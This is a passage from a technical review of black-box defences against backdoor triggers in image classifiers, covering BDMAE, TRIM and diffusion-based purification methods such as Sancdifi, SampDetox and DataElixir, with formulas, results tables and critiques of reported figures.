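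*Mask and Restore* proposes BDMAE (Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder), a method for black-box models. It hides parts of the image, fills them in with a masked autoencoder (MAE), and checks whether the suspect classifier's label changes. BDMAE needs only the label, not a confidence score. The MAE is a separate network trained to fill in the hidden parts of ImageNet photographs from the visible parts. BDMAE uses a published MAE without further training, so the defender doesn't have to collect clean images.

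### How BDMAE scores each part of the image

The MAE takes images of 224×224 pixels and divides them into a 14×14 grid of 196 cells. BDMAE enlarges smaller images to this size. A CIFAR-10 image becomes seven times as wide, so each cell is a little over two original pixels wide, and a 3×3 trigger in the corner falls within a block of 2×2 cells.

BDMAE then repeats the following steps 25 times, in five rounds of five:

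1. Hide a random 75% of the cells, which is 147 of the 196.
2. Let the MAE paint the hidden cells from the 49 visible ones.
3. Shrink the painted cells back to the original scale and insert them into the image, leaving the visible cells unchanged.
4. Ask the suspect classifier for the label of this restored image.

At the end of each round, BDMAE merges the five restored images into one, using only the pixels the MAE painted and averaging them where it painted the same cell in several images. The masks in each round together hide every cell, so the merged image contains no original pixels. The trigger should be gone unless the MAE has painted it back in.

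The image-based score measures how much each cell differs from its repainted version:

S_image = (1/N) Σ_o [1 − SSIM(x, x̃_o)]

Here x is the original image, x̃_o is the merged image from round o, and N is the number of rounds. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images window by window in brightness, contrast and pattern. It is 1 where they match and can fall to −1. BDMAE resizes the resulting map to 14×14, so each cell has one score. A patch of sky gets a low score because the MAE can predict it from its surroundings. A trigger unrelated to the scene should get a high score, but feathers or lettering may too.

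The label-based score records which cells were hidden when the label changed:

S_label = (1/NM) Σ_o Σ_i m_oi · [f(x̃_oi) ≠ f(x)]

M is the number of masks per round, and f is the classifier. The grid m_oi has a 1 in every cell that mask i of round o hides and a 0 elsewhere. The square bracket equals 1 if the restored image x̃_oi gets a different label from the original, and 0 otherwise. A cell's score is thus the share of all 25 masks that hid the cell and changed the label.

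### The odds of hiding a whole trigger

A random mask hides a one-cell trigger 75% of the time. It hides all four cells of a 2×2 trigger with a probability of

(147/196) × (146/195) × (145/194) × (144/193) ≈ 0.31

and all nine cells of a 3×3 block only about 7% of the time.

The label-based score suits small triggers. Suppose the label changes exactly when a mask hides the whole trigger. The trigger's cells then get the highest possible score, because every mask that changed the label hid them. An ordinary cell gets the same score if all of those masks happened to hide it too. With 25 independent masks, about one ordinary cell in the image would tie with a one-cell trigger, about 24 with a four-cell trigger and about 117 with a nine-cell trigger. With that many ties in the nine-cell case, the score would do little to locate the trigger.

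Many real backdoors fail as soon as part of the trigger is missing, which makes large triggers easier to find than the calculation suggests. But painting errors can also change the label, which adds noise for triggers of every size. The image-based score doesn't depend on hiding the whole trigger at once, so BDMAE's designers expect it to help with large and complex triggers.

### Refining the scores and repainting the image

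Both scores are noisy, so BDMAE refines each in ten further steps, using the fact that the parts of a trigger usually touch. In each step, it takes the highest-scoring cells and selects half of them to hide, starting with the top one. To choose each subsequent cell, it adds 0.5 to the score of every candidate that touches a selected cell, multiplies every candidate's score by its own random number between 0 and 1, and picks the candidate with the highest result. The MAE then repaints the selected half. If the label changes, BDMAE adds 0.05 to the scores of the selected cells and subtracts 0.05 from those of the other half. If the label stays the same, it does the opposite.

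Each cell's final score is the average of its two refined scores. BDMAE uses five cut-offs, from 0.6 down to 0.4. For each one, it makes a restored image by repainting the cells that score above the cut-off, and it then averages the repainted parts. Cells below all five cut-offs keep their original pixels. If more than a quarter of the cells exceed the lowest cut-off, BDMAE raises all five until no more than 49 cells do. BDMAE then returns the classifier's label for the resulting image.

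At these settings, BDMAE queries the classifier about 47 times per image: once for the original, 25 times for the scores, 20 times for the refinement and once at the end. A paid service would presumably charge for every query. Yu and colleagues measured 0.21 seconds per image for BDMAE on a fast graphics card, compared with 0.005 seconds for ShrinkPad.

### Results against local triggers

*Mask and Restore* focuses on triggers confined to small areas. Its main tests used white or coloured squares of 1×1 to 3×3 pixels, along with 15×15 icons on larger images. The table gives results in percent for the larger of two MAEs, averaged over the triggers. VGGFace2 is a collection of face photographs, and the number after "ImageNet" is the number of classes. (ImageNet10 has different classes from Imagenette.)

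| Dataset | CA before | CA after | PA after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.5 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| VGGFace2 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet10 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet50 | 84.0 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet100 | 82.3 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

BDMAE reduced the attack success rate from about 99% to about 1% on CIFAR-10, from 100% to 2.2% on VGGFace2, and from 89.2% to 3.9% on ImageNet10. On the two datasets of small images, it recovered most of the true labels and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

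On ImageNet100, however, CA dropped by almost 13 points. A classifier without a backdoor lost about as much, falling from 82.7% to 69.8%, so the backdoor isn't responsible. The researchers write that BDMAE minimally affects clean models, which is true of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but not of the larger ImageNet subsets. The quality of the repainting also affects CA, which was only 59.0% on ImageNet100 with the smaller MAE. A better generative model might therefore reduce the loss further.

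The researchers also ran BDMAE with each score alone. The next table gives CA / PA / ASR for three coloured squares. The CIFAR-10 columns are for the smaller MAE and the ImageNet50 column for the larger one.

| Scores used | CIFAR-10, 1×1 | CIFAR-10, 3×3 | ImageNet50, 2×2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based | 92.5 / 73.4 / 20.0 | 92.4 / 90.1 / 2.9 | 71.7 / 35.8 / 52.9 |
| Label-based | 92.1 / 91.0 / 0.5 | 92.1 / 91.0 / 1.7 | 76.5 / 79.1 / 0.3 |
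| Both | 93.0 / 90.7 / 0.6 | 92.9 / 92.1 / 0.5 | 72.7 / 78.3 / 0.5 |

The label-based score accounts for most of the defense's effect against these triggers. On CIFAR-10, combining the scores helped slightly with the 3×3 square, which probably spans several cells. On ImageNet50, adding the image-based score lowered CA by almost four points and brought no benefit. Large photographs contain a lot of fine detail that the MAE can't reproduce exactly, which makes this detail look suspicious under the image-based score. In a separate test with checkerboards of increasing size on CIFAR-10, the label-based score became less effective as the trigger grew, as the masking odds suggest.

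In other ablations, which varied how often BDMAE repeats its steps, five rounds and ten refinement steps were enough on all the datasets tested. Without the bonus for cells that touch each other, the defence did worse against input-aware triggers, which are coloured curves or shapes that differ from image to image and often come in several fragments.

Even with the bonus, these were harder to stop than squares. Using the larger MAE, BDMAE cut their ASR from 98.4% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.7% to 27.4% on GTSRB. BDMAE also did only moderately well against a faint 15×15 patch of noise in the corner of ImageNet10 photographs, where ASR fell from 68.4% to 14.3% and PA reached 73.1%. Shrinking the same photographs by 28 pixels with ShrinkPad worked better, giving an ASR of 4.8% and a PA of 83.3%.

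### Comparison with repainting the whole image

The researchers also compared BDMAE with DiffPure, which adds noise to the entire image and removes it with a diffusion model. Because DiffPure is slow, they used only 500 test images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was about 16% with DiffPure and less than 1% with BDMAE. DiffPure was designed to remove barely visible adversarial perturbations, and a solid coloured square can survive a small amount of noise.

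DiffPure also lowered CA, particularly on faces. In the examples shown, it changed people's expressions and features, which a face recogniser relies on. BDMAE avoids most of this damage because it leaves low-scoring cells unchanged. The comparison somewhat favours BDMAE, because every trigger was local and the researchers had to enlarge CIFAR-10's small images to 256×256 pixels for the diffusion model.

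Februus comes closer to BDMAE. On the shallow CIFAR-10 network that its creators used, it recovered about as many true labels as BDMAE. It did worse on deeper networks, and on VGGFace2 it reduced CA from 95.5% to about 65%. Careless tuning doesn't explain these poor results, because the researchers replaced its original heat maps with newer kinds and chose the best of three cut-offs for each attack.

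BDMAE's evaluation did not include an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could use a trigger that covers more than a quarter of the image, which BDMAE can never fully repaint because of its 49-cell limit.

### Removing one segment at a time

A grid cell may contain half a trigger and part of a dog's ear. TRIM (Trigger Removal by Identifying Manipulated Regions), which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy proposed in September 2026, uses regions that follow the outlines in the picture instead. It works as follows:

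1. Divide the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects and parts of objects. Discard tiny segments and merge those that overlap heavily.
2. Set aside every segment larger than 25% of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
3. Repaint one of the remaining segments, leaving the others alone, and send the result to the suspect classifier. If the label changes, flag the segment. Repeat this for each segment.
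4. Return to the original image, repaint all flagged segments together, and use the classifier's label for the result.

For large photographs, TRIM repaints with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text and can also fill holes in existing ones. For CIFAR-10, it uses Telea's algorithm, a much older method that fills a hole with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels.

In one example, a yellow square makes the classifier label a photograph of a cassette player as a tench, a kind of fish. TRIM removes the cassette door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and several other things one by one, but the label remains "tench". When it removes the yellow square, the label changes to "cassette player".

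TRIM also keeps a cache of its earlier decisions. A separate ResNet-18 network turns every segment into a list of numbers z, which TRIM compares with those of segments it has already tested:

κ(z_i, z_j) = exp(−γ ‖z_i − z_j‖²)

The similarity score is 1 for identical segments and approaches 0 as they become less alike, at a rate set by γ. If the score exceeds 0.9, TRIM reuses the earlier decision. After 1,000 images, TRIM had to repaint only 10.23% of the candidate segments on CIFAR-10 and 27.66% on ImageNet-10.

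### TRIM's results and running time

Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM cut ASR from 97.94% to 3.77%, while CA fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ImageNet-10, ASR fell from 78.45% to 5.06% and CA from 81.58% to 76.81%. The undefended ASR is lower on ImageNet-10 because one of the five attacks succeeded only 10.46% of the time without a defense. For the other four, average ASR fell from 95.5% to 4.8%. The main results don't include PA.

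ASR on ImageNet-10 was lowest, at about 3%, when the area limit was 20% or 30% of the image. It was 10.5% with a 10% limit, perhaps because some triggers were part of larger segments that TRIM then skipped. With no limit, it was 10.6%.

Testing segments one at a time can fail when an image has two triggers. If either is enough to produce the target label, removing just one leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this problem, but ASR still fell from 91.56% to 3.45% in their test with two triggers. BDMAE should be less vulnerable, because a random mask hides two separate one-cell triggers at once about 56% of the time.

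The reported running times are hard to reconcile. One repainting with Stable Diffusion takes 5.87 seconds, and an ImageNet-10 photograph has about 51 segments, so testing all of them would take about five minutes. Even if the cache reduced the number of segments tested to 27.66% of the total, repainting would take more than 80 seconds. Yet Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report only about 7 seconds of repainting per photograph, little more than the time for one repainting. TRIM must have skipped nearly all the segments, or the figures come from different set-ups.

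With Telea's algorithm, repainting a segment and querying the classifier takes about 0.06 seconds, or about 3 seconds for 51 segments. But the published results on large photographs use Stable Diffusion, so it isn't clear how much accuracy the faster method would lose.

### When removing real content changes the label

Both defences treat a changed label as a sign that they have found a trigger. This works well on triggered images, because the trigger keeps the label fixed at the target even when other content, such as a mouse or a sheet of paper, is removed. Only removing the trigger changes the label. On a clean image, the label depends on the object, so any part whose removal changes the label is real content and should not be repainted.

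Suppose a clean photograph shows a bird against the sky, and the bird fills a tenth of the picture, which is below TRIM's area limit. Replacing the bird with sky changes the label, so TRIM flags the bird and removes it from the final image. The area limit protects only large objects, so TRIM's accuracy may depend on how closely the photographs in a dataset are cropped. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy filter the segments before testing them because they recognise that removing real content can change the label.

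Letting TRIM repaint more candidate regions can greatly reduce clean accuracy. In tests on part of ImageNet-10 with a 24×24 patch as the trigger, clean accuracy was 79.11% without a defence. Raising the share of candidate regions that TRIM may select for repainting from 0.15 to 0.50 lowered it from 78.5% to 38.2%. The attack success rate also rose, from 3.6% to 12.1%, though ordinary errors alone would give about 7% if they were spread evenly across the wrong classes.

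The cache can make the problem worse. If TRIM wrongly flags a bird's beak once, it may remove similar beaks from later images without testing them. In the same set of tests, lowering the similarity needed to reuse a decision from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced CA from 73.1% to 24.9%. TRIM could also store a weaker trigger as harmless, and ignore it from then on, when a stronger trigger hides its effect.

BDMAE's results suggest the same weakness. On ImageNet50 and ImageNet100, it classified triggered images more accurately than clean ones, by 3.5 and 4.4 points. This is probably because the refinement steps can home in on the trigger in a triggered image, whereas in a clean image the highest scores fall on fine detail or on parts of the object. The lost accuracy on clean images probably affects users more than the small remaining ASR does.

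### Triggers without a region to remove

A pattern blended over the whole image or a warp that shifts every pixel has no boundary for a defender to find. Yu and colleagues tested BDMAE against such triggers in October 2026. The table gives ASR in percent before and after the defence. The cartoon is a Hello Kitty picture on the two small-image datasets and a blue elephant on Imagenette.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
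|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100 → 0.66 | 100 → 0.30 | 97.13 → 1.64 |
| PhysicalBA patch | 100 → 16.14 | 100 → 0.34 | 69.09 → 20.54 |
| Blended noise | 100 → 30.51 | 100 → 17.67 | 99.77 → 57.03 |
| Blended cartoon | 99.62 → 97.00 | 98.95 → 98.20 | 84.44 → 0.68 |

BDMAE stopped the BadNets patches on all three datasets but did almost nothing against the Hello Kitty trigger, which still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.00% on CIFAR-10. The ASR for WaNet's warp was still 57.27% on CIFAR-10 and 14.64% on GTSRB.

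The scoring formulas suggest why BDMAE misses triggers that cover the whole image. Every mask leaves a quarter of the cells visible, and each visible cell still carries part of the trigger. If those parts are enough to keep the target label, the label never changes, so the label-based score is zero everywhere. A cell then needs an image-based score of at least 0.8 to reach the lowest cut-off, so the MAE's painting must look very different from the original. A faint cartoon or a slight warp rarely produces such a difference, so BDMAE returns the image almost unchanged.

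Yu and colleagues' measurements of image quality fit this explanation. The structural similarity between the images before and after BDMAE averaged 0.92 for the blended cartoon and 0.99 for WaNet, higher than for any other defence they tested. They point out that high similarity can mean the trigger is still there.

The Imagenette result is harder to explain this way, because BDMAE reduced the cartoon's ASR to 0.68%. Perhaps that backdoor depended mainly on one part of the elephant, which BDMAE could find and repaint. But PA was only 42.71%, compared with a CA of 79.52%, and more than half of the triggered images received a wrong label other than the target. Repainting part of the cartoon may have disabled the backdoor, while the rest still obscured the object.

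TRIM appears to do much better against blended triggers, with an ASR of about 6% on both datasets. However, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the triggers in these tests as 3×3 pixels, so the blended one was probably a faint patch, like the one in the original ShrinkPad experiments. If so, the result doesn't show how well TRIM handles patterns that cover the whole image. TRIM can't repaint any segment larger than a quarter of the picture, and removing smaller segments one at a time would leave most of such a pattern in place.

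For these triggers, *Mask and Restore* suggests transforming the whole image before running BDMAE. That might weaken the pattern, but the defender would no longer leave most of the image untouched.

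## Adding noise and denoising with a diffusion model

BDMAE and TRIM can only remove a trigger that occupies a limited region. A diffusion model can rewrite every pixel, so the defender doesn't have to find the trigger first. The defender adds random noise to the image, which partly covers both the trigger and the object, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. A model trained on ordinary photographs should restore the object but not the trigger.

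### The forward and reverse processes

The forward process adds noise in many small steps. Each step lowers the image's contrast slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t ε

Here x_t is the image after t steps, β_t is a small number that sets how much noise step t adds, and ε is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise from all the steps adds up to a single dose of Gaussian noise, so the defender can compute x_t directly from the original image x:

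x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps, so it falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise takes over. A common schedule has 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, ᾱ_t is about 0.99 after 20 steps, 0.90 after 100 and 0.40 after 300.

In the reverse process, a neural network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. It learns to do this from training images with known noise added to them. Subtracting the predicted noise ε̂ gives an estimate of the original image:

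x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

If an image is very noisy, many different pictures could have produced it, and a single estimate blurs them together. The reverse process therefore moves only one small step towards the estimate, adds a little new noise and predicts again, until it reaches step 0. A defender starts from a partly noised image, rather than the pure noise an image generator starts from, so that the result still shows the original object. The defender's main choice is how many steps of noise to add.

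### How much noise hides a trigger

Let p be the change that a trigger makes to the image x. After t steps, the noisy versions of x and x + p are both Gaussian with variance 1 − ᾱ_t, and their centres are √ᾱ_t x and √ᾱ_t (x + p). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily an observer could tell two random sources apart. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance:

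KL = ᾱ_t ‖p‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t))

The term ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared changes over all pixels and colour channels. Diffusion models usually work with values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), so a white 3×3 patch on a mid-grey background changes 27 values by 1 each, and ‖p‖² is 27. At ᾱ_t = 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × 27 / 0.2 = 121.5, and an observer who knew both images would practically never confuse them. The divergence drops below 1 only when ᾱ_t is under about 0.07, which takes roughly 510 steps on the common schedule. Even then, the observer would be right about 76% of the time. By then the picture has only about a quarter of its contrast, and the noise is nearly as strong as the difference between mid-grey and white, so little of the object remains either.

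A faint pattern can do as well as the patch by this measure. A blended trigger that changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by only 0.1 has a ‖p‖² of 30.7, slightly more than the patch has.

Light noise therefore can't erase a strong patch by itself. It may still disrupt a backdoored classifier's response to a clearly visible patch, because the classifier doesn't detect patches perfectly. If it doesn't, the denoiser has to replace the patch with something more like the images it was trained on.

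Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DATAELIXIR*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with a BadNets patch, then used it to clean a training set poisoned with the same patch. The classifier trained on the cleaned set had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.76%. When they used the same diffusion model against four other kinds of trigger, ASR was at most 1.54%. The diffusion model evidently restored the patch because it had learned to reproduce it from its own training images.

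### From adversarial examples to backdoors

DiffPure was designed in 2022 to remove adversarial perturbations, not triggers. A backdoor trigger can be harder to remove, because the attacker has trained the classifier to respond to it. May, Tatro and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks*, was the first to use diffusion models against backdoors. They ran plain DiffPure against a BadNets patch on ResNet-50 and compared it with their own method, Sancdifi. The table gives the loss of CA in percentage points, followed by ASR in percent. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 32×32 images, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64 images.

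| Dataset | DiffPure, 100 steps | DiffPure, 200 steps | DiffPure, 300 steps | Sancdifi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 90 | 5 / 14 | 9 / 11 | 2 / 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 / 42 | 31 / 1 | 47 / 0 | 10 / 1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 / 99 | 2 / 47 | 13 / 9 | 7 / 3 |

The ASR figures probably include images from the target class, since several unrelated defences in the same study reduce ASR to 10% or 11% on CIFAR-10 and to 1% on CIFAR-100. If so, an ASR of 11% on CIFAR-10 means that the trigger had almost no effect.

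At 100 steps, the patch still worked nearly every time on two of the three datasets, as the calculation suggests. At 300 steps, it mostly failed. On the common schedule, the KL divergence for the example patch would be about 9 at 300 steps, so a perfect observer could still spot the patch 98% of the time. The denoiser or the classifier's limits must therefore account for much of the patch's failure. But 300 steps also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 47 points. Its classes include many similar animals and plants, distinguished by fine details that the denoiser can get wrong.

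### Strong noise on the most important pixels

Sancdifi applies the strong noise only to the pixels that most influence the suspect classifier:

1. Hide random parts of the image 2,000 times and record the classifier's confidence each time. An algorithm named RISE turns these records into saliency maps for the five most likely classes.
2. Select the top 5% of the pixels in each map. Together they cover between 5% and 25% of the image, depending on how much the maps overlap.
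3. Add 300 steps of noise to the selected pixels (450 on Tiny ImageNet) and denoise them. The other pixels keep their original values throughout, so the model can use them as context.
4. Add 100 steps of noise to the other pixels and denoise those, in case the trigger covers the whole image.

A 3×3 patch should fall well within the selected pixels. The method needs no access to the classifier's parameters, but it needs confidence scores and at least 2,000 queries per image, whereas BDMAE uses 47 queries and needs only labels.

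On the two CIFAR datasets, Sancdifi kept CA higher against the BadNets patch than DiffPure did at any setting that stopped the attack. ShrinkPad did about as well as Sancdifi on ResNet-50, with ASRs of 11%, 1% and 1% on the three datasets and a smaller loss of CA on all but Tiny ImageNet. But it did worse at stopping the attack on other classifiers. On CIFAR-100, ShrinkPad left an ASR of 35% on EfficientNet, a convolutional network, and 67% on a vision transformer, while Sancdifi cut both to 1%. However, Sancdifi lowered CA by 13 and 17 points on these classifiers, compared with 0 and 3 for ShrinkPad.

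Results for other triggers were mixed. For WaNet, May and colleagues report an attack success rate of 2% on CIFAR-100, with a 14-point loss in clean accuracy, and 1% on CIFAR-10, with a 5-point loss. For TrojanNN, the attack success rate was 1% on CIFAR-100 but 35% on CIFAR-10.

The second pass mattered most for a barely visible pattern spread over the whole image. On CIFAR-100, that pattern's ASR was 84% without the second pass and 20% with it. Raising the second pass from 100 to 150 steps cut ASR further to 3%, but the loss of CA grew from 5 to 15 points. May and colleagues write that the longer pass doesn't notably harm performance on ordinary BadNets models, although CA losses there rose from 18 to 23 points. (In the main results, the same 100-step setting cost only 10.)

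The Sancdifi paper does not report PA, but *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) re-tested the method on CIFAR-10 with another ResNet and did. On a BadNets model, PA reached 89.55% while CA fell from 92.00% to 76.59%, so triggered images were classified correctly more often than clean ones. This is probably because Sancdifi puts its strongest noise on the most important pixels, which in a clean image belong to the object. BDMAE showed the same pattern on large photographs, probably for a similar reason. Against WaNet, Sancdifi's PA was only 42.97%.

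### Weak noise everywhere, then strong noise on visible triggers

Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid both this damage and queries to the classifier. They first studied how much noise different triggers withstand. For ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with 200 images each, they measured the trigger's visibility as (1 − SSIM)/2 between the clean and triggered images. They then mixed in random noise until the classifier's label changed. Triggers with a visibility below 0.13 failed under light noise, and only more visible triggers withstood more.

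SampDetox, the resulting defence, has two stages. The first adds 20 steps of noise to the whole image and then denoises it, which is meant to destroy faint triggers. A diffusion model trained on clean images should reproduce ordinary content well but conspicuous triggers badly, so the second stage compares each pixel before and after the first stage and adds more noise where the two differ more, up to 120 steps. (The printed algorithm multiplies 120 by the similarity score, which would put the most noise on the least changed pixels, so it should presumably use dissimilarity.) The second denoising includes each pixel only once the process has come down to that pixel's noise level.

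The table gives CA / PA / ASR in percent on CIFAR-10 for six of the ten attacks. SIG uses wave-like stripes across the whole picture as its trigger.

| Attack | CA with no defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.00 | 90.12 / 88.15 / 6.61 | 89.57 / 90.15 / 2.11 |
| TrojanNN | 93.20 | 92.54 / 35.51 / 46.86 | 92.78 / 89.95 / 1.86 |
| SIG | 84.94 | 83.10 / 9.48 / 92.33 | 83.71 / 65.06 / 11.03 |
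| Blended | 93.85 | 88.65 / 86.65 / 1.86 | 90.23 / 86.65 / 1.96 |
| WaNet | 91.43 | 89.43 / 88.91 / 5.60 | 89.34 / 88.92 / 5.59 |
| Sample-specific | 93.57 | 90.92 / 86.50 / 1.61 | 90.74 / 86.51 / 1.60 |

Over all ten attacks, SampDetox brought average ASR to 3.6% and PA to 84.2%, and lowered CA by 2.3 points. The first stage was enough for the faint triggers, and the second made a large difference for TrojanNN and SIG. SIG's stripes cover the object as well as the background, which may be why PA reached only 65% on that attack.

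Yang and colleagues justify the method by proving that the KL divergence between the noised clean and triggered images falls with every forward step. This result is true, but it doesn't show that 20 steps are enough. On the common schedule, the example patch would still have a divergence of about 2,300 after 20 steps and about 80 after 120, so the triggers must fail for another reason.

In one of their ablations, the noise alone seems to have disrupted the backdoors, and the denoiser mainly made the object recognisable again. With noise but no denoising, ASR was 3.93% for BadNets and 1.53% for the blended trigger, about as low as with the full method, but CA was only 56% to 59%. The ablation result conflicts with the 2020 ShrinkPad experiments, in which the BadNets patch still worked every time under noise strong enough to ruin clean accuracy. May and colleagues also found an ASR of 90% after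 100 steps of noise and denoising, while SampDetox's first stage cut it to 6.61% with 20. The two groups used different classifiers and attack software, and a step can also mean a different amount of noise on another schedule. It is hard to say which difference matters most, but how well a patch withstands noise clearly depends on more than the patch itself.

Tests on CIFAR-10 determined the noise levels. With only the first stage, raising the noise from 5 to 20 steps cut average ASR for the less visible triggers from 27.58% to 1.73%. Raising it to 40 steps brought no further benefit and lowered CA from 90.65% to 82.30%. In the second stage, 120 steps gave the best PA for the visible triggers, and CA hardly changed between 40 and 250 steps. The stable CA makes sense if clean images contain few regions that the first stage reproduces badly.

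### SampDetox on traffic signs and large photographs

SampDetox did much worse in the tests that Yu and colleagues ran in 2026. The table gives averages over five attacks, in percent.

| Dataset | CA before | CA after | PA after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.36 | 78.13 | 74.45 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB | 98.08 | 51.94 | 46.98 | 5.27 |
| Imagenette | 86.15 | 85.65 | 59.05 | 29.44 |

The loss on traffic signs probably comes from the diffusion model. Yu and colleagues gave the defences no clean task data, so the model had presumably not been trained on GTSRB and redrew the signs inaccurately. May and colleagues had measured a similar effect. When they purified CIFAR-100 images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, Sancdifi's loss of CA rose from 10 to 24 points, even though the two datasets show similar subjects. A defender without clean data can download a general diffusion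 model, but it may not accurately reproduce the details that matter for the task.

On Imagenette, most of the remaining ASR comes from the blended noise trigger, which still succeeded 97.71% of the time, compared with 0.72% on CIFAR-10. Image size may partly explain this. A 256×256 photograph has 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so a pattern with the same strength at each pixel has 64 times the ‖p‖², and the same number of steps hides it far less well. But size can't fully explain the difference, because the blended cartoon, which was half as strong at each pixel, almost always failed on the same photographs. The denoiser may also preserve a pattern of random dots as if it were fine texture.

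The repeated denoising is slow. Yang and colleagues measured about 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or 0.07 seconds with DDIM, a sampling method that needs fewer steps. Yu and colleagues measured 12.2 seconds for a 256×256 photograph.

### A training-set cleaner used at test time

Zhou and colleagues built DataElixir for training a backdoor-free classifier on images collected from untrusted sources. They first train a suspect classifier on the raw images, then put every image through five rounds of noising and denoising, with 150 steps per round. They keep the last ten intermediate images from each round, which gives 50 candidates per original, and label them all with the suspect classifier.

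If all the candidates keep the original label, the image is probably clean. If they agree on a different label, the first round probably removed a trigger. If the second most common label occurs at least five times, the image is suspicious, because its label may have changed from the target class to the true class partway through. The defender then looks for a class with unusually many such images, or with unusually varied candidate labels, since images with the target label come from many classes. Finally, the defender replaces each poisoned image with a clean candidate and corrects the label.

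DataElixir found 97.92% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.27% of the clean ones in tests against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, including blended, warping and sample-specific triggers. The newly trained classifiers had an average accuracy of 93.35% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.51%. When the diffusion model was trained only on celebrity faces, ASR was still at most 1.36% in the five attacks tested, but accuracy fell to around 90%.

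At test time, no new classifier is trained and each image must be labelled correctly right away, so Yu and colleagues applied only the detection and purification steps to incoming images. Average CA fell only slightly, from 89.36% to 88.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.08% to 94.83% on GTSRB, because images that the method doesn't flag pass through unchanged. ASR was only 1.32% on CIFAR-10 and 13.62% on GTSRB, but PA was also low, at 68.94% and 34.34%. Most of the triggered traffic signs in GTSRB therefore received a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

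The original design may explain this, because Zhou and colleagues select a candidate that differs substantially from the original image to make sure that the trigger is gone. A somewhat distorted image of a frog does little harm in a training set of 50,000 images, but at test time the suspect classifier has to recognise that particular frog. The trigger also remains intact in any image the detector misses. On GTSRB, WaNet still succeeded 56.13% of the time, and on Imagenette the blended noise succeeded 96.66% of the time. The five rounds take 15.3 seconds per photograph, which makes this the slowest of the six defences that Yu and colleagues timed.

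### Separate treatment for each kind of trigger

SampDetox's measure of visibility has a weakness, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, point out. It averages over the whole image, so a BadNets patch counts as hardly visible because it covers so few pixels. In Yang and colleagues' own figures, the patch's visibility is 0.052, lower than the blended trigger's 0.067. A defence that relies on this measure may put too little noise on the patch. BDFirewall instead sorts triggers by how strongly they alter the area they cover, and has a separate stage for each of three types:

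1. For high-visibility triggers, which replace pixels outright, one network marks the pixels that don't belong and another repaints them.
2. For semi-visible triggers, such as a blended cartoon, a U-Net predicts the trigger from the mixture, and the defence subtracts it.
3. For low-visibility triggers, such as WaNet's warp, a diffusion model adds 20 steps of noise and removes it.

The first stage has to come before any noise or subtraction is applied to the whole image, because either would blur the sharp local differences that the first stage relies on. Noise would also make a blended pattern harder to separate from the picture.

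The defender trains the first two stages with made-up triggers, which are either patches of random shape, colour and position or patterns blended in at strengths between 0.1 and 0.4. The second stage assumes that clean images resemble each other more than unknown triggers do, so the network learns to treat the picture as noise and recover whatever doesn't fit it. The published equations don't quite work, however, because in them the network learns to output the full-strength trigger, and subtracting that from a mixture containing only a fraction of it would leave a negative of the trigger. In practice the network presumably outputs a weaker version.

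BDFirewall never queries the classifier, but it needs clean images from the task. Li, Zhu and colleagues assume access to a small clean dataset with the same classes and train their networks on it. Yu and colleagues object that the method also needs clean images to set its detection thresholds, and they left it out of their comparison.

Li, Zhu and colleagues compared BDFirewall with SampDetox and ZIP, another diffusion-based defence, against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. They report that BDFirewall lowered ASR by 33.25% more than the competitors on average, raised PA by 29.64% more, and ran up to 111 times faster. The speed is plausible, since BDFirewall uses 20 denoising steps while SampDetox uses 140 and ZIP uses 1,000. The other two figures are harder to interpret. The paper's ASR advantages over the best competitor on the three datasets are 56.71%, 49.90% and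 73.35%, which average 60% rather than 33%. If these are percentage points, the best competitor must have left an ASR of at least 57% on CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues had reported 3.6% for SampDetox. Either the percentages are relative or SampDetox performed far worse in this test than in Yang and colleagues' own.

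## Restoring a degraded image with guided diffusion

DiffPure, Sancdifi and SampDetox all start denoising from a noisy copy of the incoming image, which still contains traces of the trigger. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposes ZIP, which blurs the image and then uses a diffusion model to generate a new one from pure noise. The blurred image guides the model, which only has to supply the detail that the blur removed.

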